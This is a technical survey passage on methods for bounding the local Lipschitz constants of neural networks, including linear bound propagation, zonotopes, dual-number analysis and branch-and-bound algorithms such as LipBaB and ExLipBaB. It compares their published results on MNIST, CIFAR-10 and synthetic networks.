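Shi and colleagues repeated their synthetic-data comparison on networks of different depths, with 32 neurons per hidden layer. The radius appears to be 0.1, since their results for a 64-neuron network with the same settings match those at 0.1 in the radius sweep. The table shows the ℓ∞ bounds, again with LipSDP's result converted from the Euclidean norm.

| Method | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
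|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 15.42 | 12.32 | timed out |
| Linear bound propagation | 16.00 | 13.24 | 35.64 |
| RecurJac | 15.45 | 13.95 | 195.16 |
| LipSDP (global) | 25.88 | 24.57 | 49.00 |
| Product bound (global) | 29.25 | 36.99 | 180.87 |

At depth 4, the bound from linear propagation is 7% too high and RecurJac's is 13% too high. At depth 8 the exact value is unknown, but it is at most 35.64, so RecurJac's bound is at least 5.4 times too large. RecurJac's bound is also above the product bound, while the bound from linear propagation is below LipSDP's. At this depth, linear propagation took 22 seconds, RecurJac 42 seconds and LipSDP about half an hour.

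At depth 2, RecurJac is instead the tighter method, coming within 0.2% of the exact value while linear propagation is 4% too high. This should not happen if both methods use the same derivative ranges, because sloped lines never give a looser bound than flat ones. If depth counts the output layer, a depth-2 network has only one hidden layer, so the two methods bound each Jacobian entry in the same way and differ only in the norm.

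Different pre-activation bounds or a difference in the implementations could explain the reversal. RecurJac's program has a separate setting for these bounds, and an example command in the *RecurJac and CROWN* repository selects a variant called CROWN-adaptive. Shi and colleagues do not report which pre-activation bounds either program used, so the cause is unknown.

At depth 8, too, some of the gap between 195.16 and 35.64 may come from something other than the relaxation. Each column also appears to describe a single trained network. For larger image networks, Shi and colleagues ran RecurJac's relaxation inside their own program, which better isolates its effect, and the sloped lines again gave smaller bounds.

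### Zonotopes for networks with many outputs

A generative model turns a short vector into an image, so its Jacobian has a row for every pixel. Bounding the rows separately ignores how they vary together. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, Jordan and Dimakis (2021) instead bound vector-Jacobian products, the vectors Jᵀu that backpropagation computes, where u assigns a weight to each output. Their method, ZLip, encloses the set of all such vectors as the input varies over the region and each entry of u varies between −1 and 1.

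The largest ℓ1 norm in this set bounds the Lipschitz constant when the ℓ∞ norm measures input changes and the ℓ1 norm measures output changes. The ℓ1 norm sums the changes in all outputs, so these constants are not comparable with those in the table above. They are also upper bounds for any other ℓp norm on the output, because no ℓp norm of a vector exceeds its ℓ1 norm.

ZLip represents the set as a zonotope, which consists of all the vectors

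c + E · e, where every entry of e lies between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, and each column of E is a direction in which the set extends. A box is a special case in which each column affects only one coordinate. In a general zonotope, several coordinates can depend on the same entry of e, so the set can represent how they vary together.

Multiplying a zonotope by a weight matrix W gives another zonotope exactly, with centre Wc and columns WE. Multiplying by an uncertain derivative does not, so ZLip encloses the result in a slightly larger zonotope. For an unstable ReLU neuron whose entry y has an unknown sign, write the derivative d as 1/2 plus an error of at most 1/2. Then

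d · y = y/2 + an error of at most M/2,

where M is the larger of |L| and |U|. The first part keeps its connection with the other coordinates. The error adds a new column to E.

This encloses d · y between two parallel lines. Jordan and Dimakis give a procedure for finding the narrowest such pair, and also use it for the forward pass through activations such as tanh. Shi and colleagues allow the two lines to have different slopes, so their bounds are at least as tight for a single neuron.

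Parallel lines loosen the bound for the example network on [−1, 1]. With the midpoint slope, s · (p + q) becomes (p + q)/2 plus an error of magnitude at most 1. Adding −p + (p − q) gives (p − q)/2 plus the same error. This sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5, so the bound is 1.5, compared with 1 for linear propagation and 2 for RecurJac.

A single backward pass describes all the entries together, for every u. An entry's range in the zonotope is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of E, so no new propagation is needed at each layer.

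The last step is to find the largest ℓ1 norm over the final zonotope. Jordan and Dimakis show that this is equivalent to the Grothendieck problem, which is NP-hard. A semidefinite relaxation comes within a factor of 1.783 of the maximum but can be slow. They instead use a looser linear-programming relaxation, which they solve in time proportional to the number of entries in E.

They tested ZLip on variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks, two kinds of generative model. The results below are average bounds for models of MNIST digits, over boxes of radius 0.05 in the space of codes:

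| Model | ZLip | Fast-Lip | ZLip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small VAE | 681 | 6,300 | 0.8 s |
| Medium VAE | 2,390 | 1,060,000 | 1.2 s |
| Big VAE | 6,560 | 57,100,000 | 1.4 s |
| DCGAN (convolutional) | 434,000 | 22,400,000 | 3.5 s |

Fast-Lip took less than 0.01 seconds on each. According to Jordan and Dimakis, its bounds are loose because intervals lose information at every weight matrix and every activation, while zonotopes lose it only at the activations. The exact Lipschitz constants of these models are unknown, so the table does not show how loose ZLip's bounds are.

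They also compared several methods on classifiers with two inputs and 100 neurons per layer. ZLip gave the tightest guaranteed bounds on the smaller networks. LipSDP's bounds were tighter at nine hidden layers but took about a thousand times as long to compute. Using ZLip's ranges in place of intervals made their exact solver up to 100 times faster.

ZLip has the same limitation as linear propagation. It encloses each layer's activation derivatives in a box, so they can vary independently of one another and of the input.

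### Dual numbers for programs with few inputs

Every method so far that starts at the output needs the pre-activation bounds before it can begin. Automatic differentiation has a forward mode that computes a function and its derivative in the same pass. It uses dual numbers, written a + bε, where a is a value and b is its derivative with respect to a chosen input. The product of two dual numbers is

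(a + bε) · (c + dε) = ac + (ad + bc)ε,

which is the product rule. A differentiable function f sends a + bε to f(a) + f′(a)bε, which is the chain rule.

*A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces both numbers with intervals, so its tool, DeepJ, tracks a range of values and a range of derivatives for every quantity it computes. When DeepJ computes the maximum or minimum of two quantities whose value ranges overlap, either one could determine the result, so it takes the smallest interval that contains both derivative ranges. A ReLU is the maximum of its input and 0, so an unstable neuron's derivative range expands to include 0. Laurel and colleagues prove that the final ranges contain the Clarke Jacobian at every input in the region.

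In the example network on [−1, 1], the input is [−1, 1] + [1, 1]ε. The derivatives of the layer 1 outputs lie in [0, 1], [−1, −1] and [1, 1], so the derivatives of the layer 2 pre-activations lie in [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. Both layer 2 neurons are unstable, but their derivative ranges already contain 0, so the ReLUs leave these ranges unchanged. The ranges sum to [−1, 1], which gives a bound of 1, the same bound that Fast-Lip gives when it starts at the input.

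On [−0.4, 0.4], linear pre-activation bounds give the true constant of 0, but DeepJ's bound is still 1 because its value ranges are plain intervals.

The advantage of dual numbers is that they work for almost any calculation, not just neural networks. Laurel and colleagues analyse networks together with image changes such as rotation, haze and contrast. Their contrast change turns a pixel value x into

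max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5α) / (1 − α))),

where α sets the strength. This involves a division and two kinks, which methods written for layered networks do not cover. In a small tanh network with two pixels and two outputs, they let α vary from 0 to 0.1. The derivatives of the outputs with respect to α lie in [−0.01, 0.19] and [−0.84, 0.012], so changing α by some amount in this range changes each output by at most 0.84 times as much.

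Forward mode needs one pass per input variable, so it suits problems with a few inputs, such as a rotation angle, better than problems with thousands of pixels. On the largest convolutional network tested for CIFAR-10, with more than 62,000 neurons, the median time per image was 15 seconds for haze and contrast and under 1.4 minutes for rotation. The bounds were up to several orders of magnitude smaller than those from a baseline that multiplies the network's global Lipschitz constant by the local Lipschitz constant of the image change.

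DeepJ can also account for floating-point rounding, so its bounds hold for every rounding mode and order of operations. This makes it 2.8 to 4.1 times slower but barely changes the bounds.

Later tools keep the forward pass but replace the intervals with more precise sets. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) carries zonotopes through automatic differentiation and reports Lipschitz bounds up to 11,850 times more precise than those of the leading interval-based tool. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reports a further improvement of up to 2,750 times over zonotope analysis on its largest convolutional network. Both figures are best cases and compare one upper bound with another, so they don't measure how close either bound is to the true constant.

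## Tightening the bounds by branch-and-bound

The bounds so far let unstable neurons switch independently of one another. Branch-and-bound reduces this freedom by dividing the problem into cases with fewer unstable neurons. The same bounding methods give tighter results on each case, but the algorithm has to run them many times.

The algorithm keeps a pool of cases, each with an upper bound on the norm of the Jacobian. At first the pool holds one case, the whole region. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

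1. Take the case with the largest bound out of the pool.
2. Split it into parts that together cover it.
3. Bound the Jacobian norm over each part and add the parts to the pool.
4. Report the largest bound in the pool.

The algorithm reports the largest bound over all cases. This bound is sound at every step because the cases cover the whole region, so the algorithm can stop whenever time runs out. It splits the case with the largest bound because splitting any other case would leave the reported bound unchanged.

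The individual cases need not be convex, because the algorithm only bounds ‖J‖ on each one. The largest of these bounds holds over the whole region, which is convex, as the link between the Lipschitz constant and the Jacobian requires.

### Why derivatives of 0 and 1 are enough

Splitting a ReLU neuron gives one case in which its derivative is 0 and one in which it is 1. At a kink the derivative can also be anything in between, but these values never give a larger norm. Each neuron appears once in the chain-rule product, so if every other derivative is fixed, the Jacobian is A + d · B, where d is the neuron's derivative and A and B are fixed matrices. Because a norm is convex,

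‖A + d · B‖ ≤ (1 − d) · ‖A‖ + d · ‖A + B‖ for d between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the norms at d = 0 and d = 1, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Applying this to each neuron in turn shows that some combination of zeros and ones gives the largest norm. With k unstable neurons, there are at most 2^k combinations to check.

### Splitting the example network

On [−1, 1], the first neuron of layer 1 switches at x = 0. Splitting the interval there fixes the neuron's derivative s in each half, and linear pre-activation bounds then show that a different neuron of layer 2 is off in each half. For x ≥ 0, the pre-activations of layer 2 are x − 0.5 and −0.5, so q = 0. For x ≤ 0, they are −0.5 and −x − 0.5, so p = 0.

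Starting from the output, the partial product Y₂ = (p + q, p, p − q) becomes (p, p, p) on the right half and (q, 0, −q) on the left. The Lipschitz bounds are:

| Case | s | p | q | Fast-Lip | RecurJac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region, −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Left half, −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right half, 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The overall bound is the larger of the two halves' bounds, so it falls from 3 to 2 for Fast-Lip and from 2 to the exact value, 1, for RecurJac.

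Fast-Lip needs one more split. Its largest bound is on the right half, where only p is uncertain. Splitting that half at x = 0.5 gives J = 0 for p = 0 and J = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for p = 1. The pool now contains the bounds 1, 0 and 1, so Fast-Lip also reaches the true constant.

The first split helps only because it makes neurons in layer 2 stable. If the pre-activation bounds come from plain intervals, both neurons in layer 2 remain unstable in each half. With s = 1 and both p and q uncertain, the Fast-Lip bound then stays at 3 and the RecurJac bound stays at 2.

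### Splitting inputs or neurons

In the example, cutting the input region at x = 0 is the same as splitting a neuron. In general, an algorithm can cut the input box along one coordinate, which produces two smaller boxes, or split a neuron into its on and off cases, which divides the region along the inputs where that neuron switches.

Smaller boxes are convenient because every bounding method already accepts them, and recomputing the pre-activation bounds can make neurons in every layer stable. However, halving every side of a box of 784-pixel images produces 2^784 boxes, which is too many to bound individually.

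Cutting the input works well for control systems, which often have only a few state variables. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that *α,β-CROWN*, a verifier that combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound, can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once on a graphics processor. The verifier also handles continuous-time systems, where the conditions to be verified contain Jacobians. Boxes can also be cut off-centre. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) favours cuts through the system's equilibrium, because the quantity that must be proved positive is close to zero there.

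Splitting neurons directly addresses the source of the uncertainty, and the worst-case number of cases depends on the number of unstable neurons instead of the number of input dimensions. But a neuron split can create cases that contain no input points. The function σ(x) − σ(−x) is an example of how the choices differ. Its bound is 2 on any region around zero, although its Lipschitz constant is 1.

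- Cutting the input at exactly 0 gives the true constant. If no cut lands on 0, some box always has 0 in its interior, so the bound stays at 2.
- Splitting both neurons gives four cases. In one of them both neurons are on, which no input can produce, and the derivative is 2. The bound therefore stays at 2 unless the algorithm detects that this case is empty.

### LipBaB: removing empty cases

*LipBaB* (2021) introduced a method for ReLU networks that does detect empty cases. The method stores each case as an activation pattern, which marks every neuron as on, off or undecided, and a list of linear inequalities that describe the inputs in the case.

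The algorithm always splits an undecided neuron in the first layer that has one. All neurons in earlier layers are already decided, so the pre-activation z of the chosen neuron is a linear function of the input. The algorithm adds z < 0 to the inequalities for one part and z > 0 to those for the other. It then uses a linear-programming solver to check each part and discards the part if no input satisfies all its inequalities.

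For each remaining part, LipBaB goes through the undecided neurons in order and uses the solver to check whether each can be on for some inputs and off for others. If only one state is possible, it fixes the neuron in that state. It stops at the first neuron for which both states are possible, which becomes the next neuron to split. Every later split therefore produces two parts that contain inputs. If the network has m linear pieces in the region, the algorithm creates at most 2m − 1 parts, counting the original region and every part that it later splits.

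LipBaB bounds the Jacobian in each case by multiplying interval matrices starting from the input, as one version of Fast-Lip does. If a case has no undecided neurons, the network is linear there, so the norm of its Jacobian can be computed exactly. This norm is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for the whole region. LipBaB stops when the largest upper bound in the pool equals the largest lower bound it has found.

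The example network has four linear pieces on [−1, 1], so LipBaB creates at most seven cases, and here it needs only five. The interval bound from the input side is already 1, but LipBaB does not yet have a matching lower bound to show that this is exact. It splits the region at x = 0 and then splits one of the halves at its kink. One of the resulting linear pieces has slope 1 or −1, which gives a lower bound of 1, so the algorithm stops.

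A user can also stop LipBaB once the upper bound is within a chosen factor of the lower bound. *LipBaB* reports these ℓ∞ constants for small classifiers:

| Layer sizes, from inputs to outputs | First bound | Bound within a factor of 2 | Exact constant | Time to exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 3 | 14.7 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0.06 s |
| 10, 15, 10, 3 | 25.2 | 19.5 | 16.3 | 0.27 s |
| 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | 183.0 | 82.9 | 72.3 | 2.97 s |
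| 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | 272.4 | 63.0 | 39.1 | 60 s |

On the largest network, the first bound is seven times the exact constant. The bound falls to 1.6 times the exact constant after 19 seconds and reaches it after another 41 seconds. The early splits remove most of the excess, while the number of cases keeps growing.

The linear-programming solver works to a tolerance of about 10⁻⁷, so it may occasionally accept a case that contains no inputs. The result can then be slightly above the true constant but is still a sound upper bound. Wrongly discarding a case that contains inputs would be more serious, because the result could be below the true constant.

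### ExLipBaB: other piecewise linear networks

In February 2026, Splittgerber introduced ExLipBaB, which extends LipBaB to any network whose layers are continuous and piecewise linear. Such layers include max-pooling and GroupSort, an activation that sorts the values within each group of neurons. ExLipBaB also allows different ℓp norms for the input and output. As a check, Splittgerber recomputed the Lipschitz constants of LipBaB's four networks and matched them to more than ten decimal places.

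With GroupSort, one neuron's output may depend on several pre-activations, so a split cannot just set a derivative to 0 or 1. For a pair of values a and b, the layer either keeps their order or swaps them. ExLipBaB splits the problem into the cases a ≤ b and a ≥ b, and sorting the pair is linear in each. A group of size g has g! possible orders, so a pair has two and a group of four has 24.

Splittgerber trained networks on three tables of data and computed their global constants in the Euclidean norm. MaxMin is GroupSort with pairs.

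| Data | Layer sizes | Activation | Product bound | First interval bound | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | ReLU | 14.27 | 15.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.92 | 4.49 | 358 s |
| Wine quality | 11, 12, 12, 1 | ReLU | 5.86 | 4.78 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine quality | 11, 12, 12, 1 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 11.09 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
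| Wine quality | 11, 24, 24, 1 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 25.3 | 4.23 | 377 s |
| Bike sharing | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | ReLU | 30,848 | 20,846 | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |

Splittgerber's table lists both wine quality and bike sharing as the dataset for the network with layers of 24 neurons, but the network's 11 inputs match the wine data. The computation did not finish within 12 hours for the ReLU network of the same size, or within 24 hours for a MaxMin network for the bike-sharing data.

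The first interval bound for MaxMin can be several times the product bound. This is probably partly because each output of an undecided pair could equal either input, so all four derivatives of the pair range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic then allows all four to be 1 at once, which can double a vector's Euclidean norm, although sorting two values never increases it. Splitting the pair removes this error.

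For the MaxMin network with layers of 24 neurons, the time fell as the region shrank, from 365 seconds when each input could range from −1 to 1, to 136 seconds for −0.4 to 0.4 and 40 seconds for −0.2 to 0.2.

ExLipBaB can begin with a lower bound from sampled Jacobians and discard any case whose upper bound is below it. On the wine network with layers of 12 ReLU neurons, five million sample points took 2.65 seconds and gave a lower bound of 1.677, close to the exact constant of 1.74. Discarding cases saved memory by making the pool much smaller, but the number of iterations stayed the same because the algorithm always splits the case with the largest bound and would finish before reaching any of the discarded cases. On the larger MaxMin network, sampling eliminated only one case, because the best sample gave only 1.629 against an exact constant of 4.23. With 11 inputs, five million grid points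 allow only about four values per input.

Exact constants are also useful for testing other methods. LipSDP should give an upper bound, but Splittgerber reports that on the bike-sharing ReLU network, two of LipSDP's three variants did not converge and the third returned 5,895, a little over half the exact constant. Without the exact constant, 5,895 would have looked like the tightest bound available.

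### Splitting neurons without updating the others

Exact enumeration takes hours on some networks with only a few dozen neurons. Shi and colleagues instead add branch-and-bound to linear bound propagation and stop the search after a fixed time. Their algorithm takes a batch of the cases with the largest bounds, splits one neuron in each, and bounds all the new cases together on a GPU.

In each new case, the derivative of the split neuron is 0 or 1, while the pre-activation bounds of all other neurons stay the same. Keeping these bounds avoids both another pass through the forward network and the linear programs that LipBaB solves. However, it also means that a split cannot make other neurons stable, as fixing s did for neurons in layer 2 in the example on [−1, 1].

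Even so, such a split can tighten the bound. On [−3, 3], linear propagation gave an upper limit of 2.5 for J = s₁ · (p + q) − s₂ · p + s₃ · (p − q). Splitting the third neuron removes the need for a sloped line in the last term:

- If s₃ = 1, J is at most (p + q) + (p − q) = 2p, which is at most 2.
- If s₃ = 0, J is at most p + q, which is also at most 2.

The lower limit is −1 in both cases, so the Lipschitz bound falls to 2, the true constant on this region.

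#### Choosing a neuron

Bounding the result of every possible split would take too long, so Shi and colleagues give each unstable neuron a score and split the one with the highest. If L and U are the limits on the entry of the partial product that the neuron's derivative multiplies, the score is

½ · (U − L)² · (the coefficient from the bound propagation).

When L < 0 < U, the first part is the area between the two sloped lines. Splitting the neuron removes this gap, and the coefficient estimates how strongly the gap affects the final bound.

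In the example on [−3, 3], the entries for the three neurons of layer 1 lie in [0, 2], [0, 1] and [−1, 1], with areas 2, 0.5 and 2. All the coefficients have size 1, so the first and third neurons tie. Splitting the third makes the bound exact, but splitting the first leaves it at 2.5. The first neuron's entry, p + q, is never negative, so the upper limit already uses s₁ = 1, and the bound stays the same in the case where s₁ = 1.

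The formula also gives a score of zero to every neuron in the last hidden layer, because the entries there are fixed output weights, so U = L. Splitting on such a neuron can still help, as in this example, where fixing p and then recomputing the limits on p − q also lowers the bound to 2. The score is a quick estimate of which split will help most, and a poor choice slows the search but never makes the bound unsound.

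#### How close the bounds get

On the synthetic networks with 32 neurons per hidden layer, branch-and-bound reached the exact value at depth 2, and at depth 4 its bound of 12.36 was within 0.04 of the exact value. At depth 8, it lowered the bound from 35.64 to 30.32 within the one-minute time limit.

The depth-4 run probably leaves a gap because the method does not check whether a case contains any inputs. Once the case with the largest bound has no unstable neurons left, further splitting cannot lower the result, even if no input produces that activation pattern. The run ended after only 16 seconds, so lack of time does not explain the gap.

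Newer verifiers use the information from a split to tighten other bounds. α,β-CROWN can include the condition on the split neuron in bound propagation through Lagrange multipliers, extra variables that penalise violations of the condition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a recent addition, Clip-and-Verify, that also tightens the bounds on intermediate layers after either kind of split. When verifying neural Lyapunov functions, it can reduce the problem size and total running time by more than half, but the effect on Lipschitz bounds may differ.

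### Why splitting helped one MNIST network and not another

Shi and colleagues also tested branch-and-bound on two MNIST classifiers, with a limit of 60 seconds per image. The ℓ∞ bounds and times below are averages over the first 100 test images. LipMIP, the mixed-integer programming method of Jordan and Dimakis, would be exact if it finished.

| Method | Fully connected: bound | Time | Convolutional: bound | Time |
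|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 3,257 | under 0.01 s | 80,240 | under 0.01 s |
| LipMIP, stopped after 120 s | 14,219 | 121 s | none | – |
| LipBaB | 948 | 63 s | none | – |
| RecurJac | 1,091 | 0.2 s | 12,515 | 115 s |
| Linear propagation | 688 | 5.0 s | 5,473 | 8.2 s |
| Linear propagation with branch-and-bound | 397 | 52 s | 5,459 | 60 s |

Branch-and-bound lowered the bound by 42% on the fully connected network but by only 0.3% on the convolutional one. Repeating the experiment with five random initialisations of each network gave almost the same reductions.

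The main reason is probably the number of unstable neurons. Shi and colleagues do not report this number, but the architectures limit it. The fully connected network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, so at most 40 can be unstable. The convolutional network applies two layers of eight 4 × 4 filters to a 28 × 28 image without padding, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons, so at most 5,000 + 3,872 + 100 = 8,972 can be unstable.

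The overall bound is the largest bound of any case in the pool, so it falls only when every case with a large bound has improved. Fixing k neurons in every case takes 2^k cases, so about a thousand cases are enough to fix ten neurons in each. Ten neurons are at least a quarter of the unstable neurons in the fully connected network. In the convolutional network, they are about a tenth of a percent of the unstable neurons if most of its neurons are unstable, and the rest still contribute their full uncertainty.

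The table also shows how much the method used to bound each case matters. After a minute of splitting, LipBaB's interval bounds were still looser than those from a single five-second run of linear propagation.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes the method of Shi and colleagues as nearly as tight as mixed-integer programming and able to scale to relatively larger models. The comparisons with exact values support the claim about tightness only for small networks. No exact value is available for the convolutional MNIST network, so its bound of 5,459 could still be far too high.

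### Splitting smooth activations

For a smooth activation, a split can narrow the derivative's range but does not make the derivative constant, and zero is not always the best place to split. Suppose the pre-activation of a tanh neuron lies between −1 and 2, so the activation's derivative lies between 0.07 and 1. Splitting at 0 narrows the range to 0.42 to 1 on the left but leaves it unchanged on the right. Splitting at 1 gives the same range on the left and narrows the range on the right to 0.07 to 0.42.

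Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, developed GenBaB, a method for choosing such points. Before verification, it computes the best split for each of many possible pairs of pre-activation bounds, which is the one that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines in the two parts. It stores these split points in a table and looks up the nearest entry during the search. If a pre-activation feeds several nonlinear operations, GenBaB minimises the sum of their areas.

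That last feature would suit Jacobian bounds, because each pre-activation determines both the neuron's output and its derivative. But GenBaB's main experiments verify properties of network outputs, such as whether a classifier's prediction stays the same, so they do not measure how much the method would tighten a Lipschitz bound.

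## Cost and looseness as networks grow

On the convolutional MNIST network, splitting ran without trouble for a minute but lowered the bound by only 0.3%. A method can finish on a large network and still give a bound too large to prove anything. Exact methods already fail to finish on some networks with about a hundred neurons. Linear bound propagation runs on networks with nearly a hundred thousand neurons, but its bounds there are too large to be of much use.

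### What the program has to multiply and store

To bound the pre-activations of a layer, linear bound propagation starts with one row of coefficients per neuron and multiplies this matrix by the weight matrix of each earlier layer. In a fully connected network with n layers, one output, and about m inputs and m neurons in each hidden layer, each product for a hidden layer takes about m³ multiplications. Layer 2 needs one product, layer 3 needs two, and the last hidden layer needs n − 2, for a total of (n − 1)(n − 2)/2.

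Shi and colleagues point out that the backward graph also needs intermediate bounds, because the sloped lines for an unstable neuron depend on the bounds of the entry that its derivative multiplies. Bounding all the partial products Yᵢ takes another (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 matrix products. Each output has its own row in Yᵢ, with its own pattern of signs, so a classifier with K classes needs K times as much work for the backward graph as a network with one output.

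Doubling the width multiplies the arithmetic by about eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four in a deep network. This growth is polynomial, whereas the time for an exact method doubles, in the worst case, with every additional unstable neuron.

Memory can become a limit before running time does. The first two convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 networks that Shi and colleagues tested have 28,800 and 25,088 neurons. A full matrix of coefficients between them has 722 million entries, which take 2.9 gigabytes in single precision. The convolution has only 9,216 weights, since the same filters apply at every position, and each neuron in the second layer depends on just 288 neurons in the first. A program that handles convolutions directly can store only 288 coefficients per second-layer neuron, which takes about 29 megabytes in total. The saving shrinks as the propagation moves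 back through more layers, because each neuron depends on a larger patch of the image.

Most of the older programs do not support convolutional layers, so Shi and colleagues had to rewrite the convolutional networks as fully connected ones for every competing method except the product bound. Their own method runs on a GPU and is well suited to it, because it relies on large matrix products and can process several outputs at once. A GPU shortens the running time but does not reduce the number of operations or the memory they need.

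### Wider networks

To test how width affects the methods, Shi and colleagues trained six small networks on synthetic data with ten classes. Three are fully connected, with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons. The other three take 8 × 8 images and have two convolutional layers with 4, 8 or 16 filters each. The radius again appears to be 0.1. "Stopped" marks the best upper bound the exact solver, LipMIP, had found after 1,000 seconds.

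| Method | 32 neurons | 64 neurons | 128 neurons | 4 filters | 8 filters | 16 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 12.13 | 102.64 (stopped) | 456.89 (stopped) | 9.54 (stopped) | 57.88 (stopped) | 628.91 (stopped) |
| LipBaB | 12.13 | 30.59 | 73.71 | 5.39 | 15.34 | 36.40 |
| Linear propagation with branch-and-bound | 12.13 | 16.30 | 28.69 | 4.69 | 8.19 | 28.60 |
| Linear propagation | 12.28 | 17.45 | 35.66 | 4.69 | 8.41 | 30.28 |
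| RecurJac | 12.38 | 20.25 | 47.23 | 5.02 | 9.02 | 38.19 |
| LipSDP (global) | 21.49 | 27.27 | none | 11.03 | none | none |
| Product bound (global) | 24.31 | 33.02 | 49.39 | 24.38 | 39.99 | 51.68 |

LipMIP, an exact method, finished only on the smallest network, in 16 seconds. On the 128-neuron network, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its bound at that point was nine times as large as the product bound, which is the crudest available and takes almost no time to compute.

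The number of unstable neurons limits LipMIP more directly than the size of the network does. On the 64-neuron network, LipMIP finished in 8 seconds at radius 0.01 and in 404 seconds at 0.05. The weights were the same in both runs, but the larger box leaves more neurons unstable.

Linear propagation took between 6.4 and 7.4 seconds on all six networks. The predicted m³ growth does not appear in these times, probably because matrices this small leave most of a GPU idle and fixed overheads take up most of the time.

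Linear propagation and RecurJac both give looser bounds as the networks get wider. At 32 neurons, linear propagation is 1% above the exact value and RecurJac is 2% above it. Exact values are not available for the wider networks, but branch and bound gives sound upper bounds on them, so any bound above the branch-and-bound result is too high by at least the difference. Linear propagation is at least 7% too high at 64 neurons and at least 24% too high at 128. RecurJac is at least 65% too high at 128.

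### Image networks with four and six layers

The largest networks in the 2022 experiments classify images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The four-layer networks have two convolutional layers with 32 filters each, a hidden layer of 256 neurons and an output layer, and the six-layer networks have two more convolutional layers. The six-layer CIFAR-10 network has 94,208 hidden neurons. Shi and colleagues ran linear propagation without branch-and-bound to save time. They used RecurJac's relaxation inside their own program because the original RecurJac program could not handle networks of this size. The ℓ∞ bounds and times are averages over the first 100 test images.

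| | CIFAR-10, 4 layers | CIFAR-10, 6 layers | Tiny-ImageNet, 4 layers | Tiny-ImageNet, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 1,707,253 | 365,293,440 | 1,512,185 | 87,148,664 |
| RecurJac's relaxation | 79,275 | 12,502,332 | 24,032 | 714,189 |
| Linear propagation | 18,638 | 1,049,448 | 4,557 | 25,096 |
| Time for linear propagation | 11 s | 30 s | 95 s | 137 s |

On the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the bound from linear propagation is about 12 times smaller than the one from RecurJac's relaxation and 348 times smaller than the product bound. Both gaps grow with depth on each dataset.

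Adding two convolutional layers multiplied the linear-propagation bound by 56 on CIFAR-10 but by only 5.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. The difference is probably due to the stride, the number of pixels by which a filter moves between positions. The Tiny-ImageNet networks use a stride of 2, so each layer has about a quarter as many positions as the one before. If the images have their usual 64 × 64 pixels, the two extra layers add 2,560 neurons, compared with 40,064 on CIFAR-10.

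The running times are consistent with the account of how much computation the bounds need. Bounds take longer to compute for the Tiny-ImageNet networks than for the CIFAR-10 networks, even though the Tiny-ImageNet networks have fewer neurons. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, compared with ten in CIFAR-10, and its images have more pixels.

### What a bound of a million guarantees

Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score 10 higher than any other class. If L bounds the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, changing every pixel by at most δ moves each score by at most Lδ. In the worst case, the correct score falls and another rises, so the gap shrinks by 2Lδ. The predicted class therefore cannot change while δ is below 5/L.

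With L at 1.05 million, this gives a radius of about 0.000005. One step in an 8-bit image is about 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than 800 times the radius, so the guaranteed box contains no 8-bit image other than the original.

Certifying a single step at this margin requires a bound below 1,275. None of the four networks in the table has an average bound that low, although the four-layer Tiny-ImageNet network comes within a factor of four. The small fully connected MNIST network has an average bound of 397 after branch-and-bound, which would certify a radius of about three steps.

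Shi and colleagues do not give the box radius used for these image results, on MNIST or on the larger datasets, so it is hard to tell how local the bounds are. A smaller box could give a much smaller bound, as the radius sweep showed. A certificate for one pixel step needs a radius only slightly above 0.0039.

The table also does not show how much of each bound is looseness and how much is real sensitivity, because no exact Lipschitz constant is available for networks of this size. The Jacobian norm at each test image would at least give a lower bound on the true constant, but the paper does not report it.

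### How looseness multiplies with depth

Feeding the example network's output into a second copy shows the effect. On [−1, 1], the first copy's output stays between 0 and 0.5. The second copy is flat on that range, so the combined function is zero everywhere in the region and its local Lipschitz constant is 0.

Interval pre-activation bounds miss this. For the first copy, they allow the two neurons of layer 2 to reach 2.5 and 1.5, so they put the output between 0 and 4. Over an input range of [0, 4], both layer 2 neurons of the second copy are unstable, and Fast-Lip from the output side gives its derivative the interval [−2, 3]. Carrying that interval back through the first copy gives:

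- first neuron of layer 1: [−4, 6]
- second neuron: [−3, 2]
- third neuron: [−5, 5]

The sum is [−12, 13], so the bound is 13. Fast-Lip's bound from the output side was 3 for one copy. The bound for two copies is more than 3² = 9 because the interval entering the first copy is already wide and each subtraction widens it again. The product bound is 6² = 36.

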